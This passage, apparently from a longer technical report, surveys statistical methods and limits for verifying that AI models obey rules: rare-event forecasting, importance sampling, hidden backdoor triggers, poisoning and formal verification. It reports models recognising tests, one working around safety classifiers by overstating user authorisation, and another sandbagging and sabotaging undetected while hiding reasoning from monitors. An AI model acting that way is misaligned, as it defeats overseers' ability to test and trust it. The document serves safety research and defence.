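The precision of a comparison depends on the number of events. Over this distance, human drivers would have had about a thousand injury crashes, so an 82% reduction is too large to be chance. But they would have caused only about three deaths, and a fleet just as dangerous would have a 5% chance of causing none. If a fleet's rate of injury crashes is 82% below that of human drivers, it needs to drive about 1.7 million miles to have a roughly 90% chance of showing that its rate is lower. To show the same reduction in deaths, it would need about 580 million miles.

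With this many events, the choice of benchmark matters more than chance. Waymo compares itself with human drivers on the streets where it operates, and adjusts for injury crashes not reported to the police. The human rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a comparison that ignored location could be badly wrong. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, found a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

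Waymo also combines miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. A developer that updates a language model every few months must likewise either start a new count with each version or assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Using Waymo's injury record to predict deaths would require assuming that deaths and injuries fall together. Statistical methods for rare violations similarly measure something more common and extrapolate from it.

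Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model samples its answers. A prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the probability that a prompt produces the forbidden behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and forecast how high p will get among a much larger number of prompts:

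1. Measure p for each of, say, 1,000 prompts, using the model's token probabilities or many sampled answers.
2. Convert each p into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the highest p to expect among n prompts.

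For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−2. The exponent has halved from −4 to −2, and a straight line implies that it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The highest p would then be about 10^−1 among 10,000 prompts and 10^−0.5, or about 0.3, among 100,000. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no violations, but a service that received 100,000 such prompts would probably produce at least one.

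The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values drawn from most common distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern.

The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each substance. In most of these tests, the forbidden behaviour was writing one specific harmful text, because its probability is easy to compute. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were that close.

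The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten. In a smaller test closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

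The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or users find new applications. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest in the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of requests, which is at least a millionfold extrapolation from 1,000 prompts. They tested it only up to a thousandfold extrapolation, because checking a larger one would have cost too much.

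### Making rare outputs common

A verifier with access to the weights can use importance sampling, which makes violations common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper, researchers adjusted a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version of it. They sampled answers from this version and gave each harmful answer the weight

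(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a violation. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no violation. The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the unsafe version rarely produces some of them, the sample will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low.

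Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in much smaller models, with one, two or four layers. The models always output the most probable token, and the task was to estimate how often a random input would produce a particular token. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

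Their importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token, but another method works without finding any. It records the model's activations just before the final step for n ordinary inputs and splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial sets, or over 4 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

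Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that do not search for inputs. If a model computed the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone could estimate that hash's probability by treating the outputs as random.

An auditor should expect worse results than these. The methods often returned an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which an auditor would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a way to score the methods without this adjustment. It found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines activations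 tended to overestimate their probability.

Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. For instance, a probability of one in 100 million is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes random changes to them, and measures what share gets past the next threshold. The estimate is the product of these shares. The method draws its activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate.

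When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method was more accurate than recombining activations for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit, recombining activations could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Both papers tested only small models and single output tokens. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviours people worry about are more likely to involve long texts or a series of actions.

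## Claims that sampling cannot certify

If n randomly sampled requests produce no violations, that is good evidence that the model breaks the rule in fewer than about 3/n of requests. Random testing cannot confirm the stronger claim that the model never breaks the rule. It also cannot confirm that a developer never trained on a text, or that a provider ran no unrecorded computation. A short proof shows how little testing can establish about a model's behaviour, even if the verifier chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

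### A hidden set of inputs

Suppose one model always obeys the rule. A second model gives the same answers except on a hidden set of inputs S, where it breaks the rule. Somebody chose S at random, so that any particular input has a probability of at most ε of being in it. The verifier asks n questions, and its chance of ever hitting S is at most nε:

1. Let the verifier question the safe model first, with any random numbers that it or the model uses fixed in advance. This produces a list of n questions. The list does not depend on S, because the safe model's answers do not.
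2. Now let the verifier question the second model. Until a question lands in S, the answers match the safe model's, so the verifier keeps asking the questions on the list.
3. The verifier therefore hits S only if at least one question on the list is in S. Each has a probability of at most ε, so the chance that at least one is in S is at most nε.

Choosing questions adaptively does not help because no answer outside the hidden set S contains a clue about where S is. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 questions have at most a 1% chance of finding S.

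ε can also be far smaller than that. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret string of ten random tokens. With Llama 3's vocabulary there are about 10^51 such strings, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains at most 991 of them. A billion prompts of that length would have about a one in 10^39 chance of including the secret string.

### When tests differ from use

The hidden set does little harm on average if users are as unlikely as the verifier to hit it. But inputs that are rare in tests can be common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

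Call any input that sets off the different behaviour a trigger. Let ε be the frequency of triggers in testing and D their frequency in deployment. The loss gap L is the difference in average harm between requests with and without a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that if the verifier draws n independent test requests, the worst-case expected error in its estimate of the deployment risk is at least

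(D · L / 4) · (1 − ε)^n.

The proof again compares a safe model with an unsafe one. With probability (1 − ε)^n, the verifier draws no trigger and sees the same evidence from both. Their true risks differ by D · L, so any number the verifier reports is off by at least D · L / 2 for one of them. If the two models are equally likely, an error that large occurs at least half the time when no trigger is drawn, so the expected error in that case is at least D · L / 4.

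If ε = one in a million, D = 10%, L = 1 and n = 10,000, the error is at least 0.025 × 0.99, or about 2.5 percentage points, even though the verifier has probably seen 10,000 perfect answers. The true minimum is twice as large, because the verifier's errors on the two models add up to at least D · L when the evidence is the same, so they average about 5 points.

Halving the bound on this error takes about 690,000 test requests of the same kind. A random sample of 29 real requests, however, would have a 95% chance of containing a trigger.

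The first of two strong assumptions is that the models agree perfectly on every input without a trigger. Training usually changes answers to other inputs too, and log-probability tracking detects those changes. But that method compares the model with an earlier version, and the verifier of a new model may not have a clean one.

The second is that triggers are much more common in use than in testing. If the hidden set is scattered at random, its average frequency in use is also ε, and Srivastava's bound for adaptive verifiers is then (ε · L / 4) · (1 − nε), or about one in 4 million with the numbers above. A large gap between the frequencies in testing and in use needs a cause, such as unrealistic tests, a person who controls when the trigger appears, or a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

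### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognised every test, obeyed the rule during tests and broke it at all other times would have ε = 0 and D = 1. Srivastava's bound would then be L/4 for every n, so extra tests would not help.

It is hard to establish whether real models do anything like this. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5, an older model, showed awareness of being in an alignment test in 14% of samples. Across all the tests, this awareness was correlated with fewer covert actions, but there was no consistent link within individual test environments. The overall correlation came from differences between the environments, so it was not clear evidence that awareness improved the model's behaviour.

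Anthropic reported more direct evidence in the February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6. The company found directions in the model's activations that represented being tested, and suppressed them. According to the commentary *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, misaligned behaviour then increased, most of all in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. This suggests that the ordinary test results were good partly because the model recognised the tests. Suppressing activations may also disturb other parts of the computation, so the experiment does not show exactly how the model behaves in real use.

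Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, an analysis of the model's activations showed that it privately considered that it might be in a test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation lasting many months, the model repeatedly encouraged a dependent user to turn to friends and a therapist. The tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise, although neither the prompts nor the answers mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the activations indicated that the model believed it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. A model that recognises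 a test may therefore behave better or worse than it would in real use. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose them because its monitoring had flagged them, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

### Deciding whether a trigger exists

A verifier with the weights could try to work out from the network itself whether a trigger exists, rather than wait for one to turn up in a sample. But even deciding whether a simple network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, and searching for triggers appears to be harder.

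Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies triggers in networks of ReLU units. A trigger here is a patch of values at specified input positions, each taken from a finite list, that makes the network choose a particular answer whatever the rest of the input is. Wurm proves that deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning it is as hard as any problem on that level.

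The hierarchy sorts problems by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate in the question. Checking one suspected patch is a first-level problem because it only asks whether the patch works for all inputs. Asking whether there is a patch that works for all inputs adds another level. Even with a machine that instantly solved any first-level problem, a verifier could not decide whether such a trigger exists if the number of calls to the machine were bounded by a fixed power of the network's size, unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt.

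Wurm's proof turns logical puzzles into networks. Take two switches, u and v, and two conditions:

- u is on or v is on
- u is on or v is off.

The network counts how many conditions hold and gives the target answer unless both do. A patch that turns switch u off is a trigger, because no setting of switch v then satisfies both conditions. Turning u on is not a trigger, since both conditions then hold for every setting of v. With many switches like u and many like v, deciding whether some setting of the u switches makes the conditions impossible to satisfy is a standard problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

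Wurm's hardness result covers patches whose values come from a finite list. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when a patch can contain any real number. Searching over real numbers can also produce false triggers. In Wurm's network for the condition "u is on or u is off", neither part counts as true when u is one half, so that value looks like a trigger although no allowed patch contains it. Wurm suggests this could explain why some detection methods reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

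### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours are undetectable by any efficient test. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who plants a trigger only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot get this protection.

An attacker can plant a trigger by training the model on examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If the attack succeeds, the model has learned to tell the two apart, so the attacker's training procedure is also a method for learning the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule equally well. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

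Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. For an easy rule, the trigger depended on the number at one secret position. For a hard rule, it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16. Attacker and defender each had the same number of labelled examples, including 10,000 triggers in the largest test:

| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
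|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples under the hard rule, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The defender needs labelled triggers, and a verifier whose questions have never hit the hidden set has none. Kaneko tried to obtain them with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. When a trigger consisted of one or two strings that both had to appear, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings it usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the response that the trigger was supposed to produce, which a verifier may not know.

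Kaneko's result does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or manipulates the randomness of training, so it gives more assurance against outsiders who contaminate a dataset than against a dishonest developer, who controls the whole process.

### How far typical models are from the worst case

All these limits concern worst cases, and most trained models may be far from the worst case. Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that typical models have hidden behaviours of this kind, and Wurm notes that a second-level problem can have easy instances. Ordinary training failed to install Kaneko's hard rule, which suggests that such training rarely produces a hidden set with no learnable pattern.

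This is a good reason not to treat every untested model as if it contained a perfect trigger. But random sampling can still miss a trigger that is both easy to learn and extremely rare, such as a secret phrase. To narrow this gap, the verifier needs information about where to look, or some way to limit what a hidden behaviour can do.

**Known structure.** Some detectors assume that triggered inputs form a separate cluster in a model's activations, and look for that cluster. Others make small changes to an input and assume that these affect triggered answers differently from ordinary ones. Srivastava points out that a randomly scattered hidden set would satisfy neither assumption. Real backdoors may have more structure. Kaneko tested three published types, based on sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns in word choice. Given labelled examples, the defender identified triggers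 with an average accuracy of 80% to 88%, about as well as the attacker's own models.

**Access to internals.** A probe is a classifier applied to a model's activations. Suppose a probe flags 90% of requests that contain a trigger and 10% of those that don't. If it flags 18% of real requests, correcting for its errors in the same way as for a grader's gives an estimated trigger frequency of 10%. With 1,000 requests, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true frequency. The sample must come from deployment or something very close to it, and the verifier must know the probe's error rates. Measuring the share of triggers it flags requires examples of triggers, which the verifier may not have. A probe is most useful when the verifier can obtain real requests but cannot easily tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.

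If a component accepts only 20 yes-or-no fields, it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a verifier can test every one. This can establish that the component never breaks a rule, if it always gives the same answer to the same input. The verifier also has to know that nothing else, such as the date or an earlier conversation, affects the answer in use. A model that accepts free text has too many possible inputs to test this way.

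**Formal verification.** For a small enough network, software can prove that a property holds for every input without testing them one by one. A small verified component can also limit what a large model does. For example, a developer could verify a gate that blocks every payment without a valid approval. A hidden trigger might still make the model request an unapproved payment, but the gate would block it. This works only if every payment goes through the gate and the model cannot forge an approval.

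The property also has to be precise. "The score never falls when a risk factor rises" is easy to state mathematically, and some network designs guarantee it by construction, but "the model never gives harmful advice" has no precise mathematical definition. Even when the property is precise, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed system, which rounds its calculations. Wurm also proves that allowing for small errors in the stored weights makes verification much harder, even for simple networks that are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

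A monitor examines real requests, so the relevant frequency is D rather than ε. If 10% of requests contain a trigger and the monitor detects half of the resulting violations, it has a 95% chance of detecting at least one in the first 59 requests.

Monitoring can also catch behaviour that is too rare for most tests to find. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A test of 10,000 completions drawn from the same traffic would have had at most a 63% chance of including at least one.

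A developer can get some of this benefit before release by simulating deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes running the model on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The simulation assumes that future use will resemble the recorded tasks, and OpenAI warns that outside customers use its models differently from its staff. OpenAI also says that finding no attacks on the decoy targets in one security test does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

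Monitoring depends on the monitor recognising violations. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found the model less likely than its predecessor to violate restrictions overall, but also less likely to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that the monitors read. A monitor that cannot block an action before it takes effect also offers little protection against a violation that does irreversible harm the first time.
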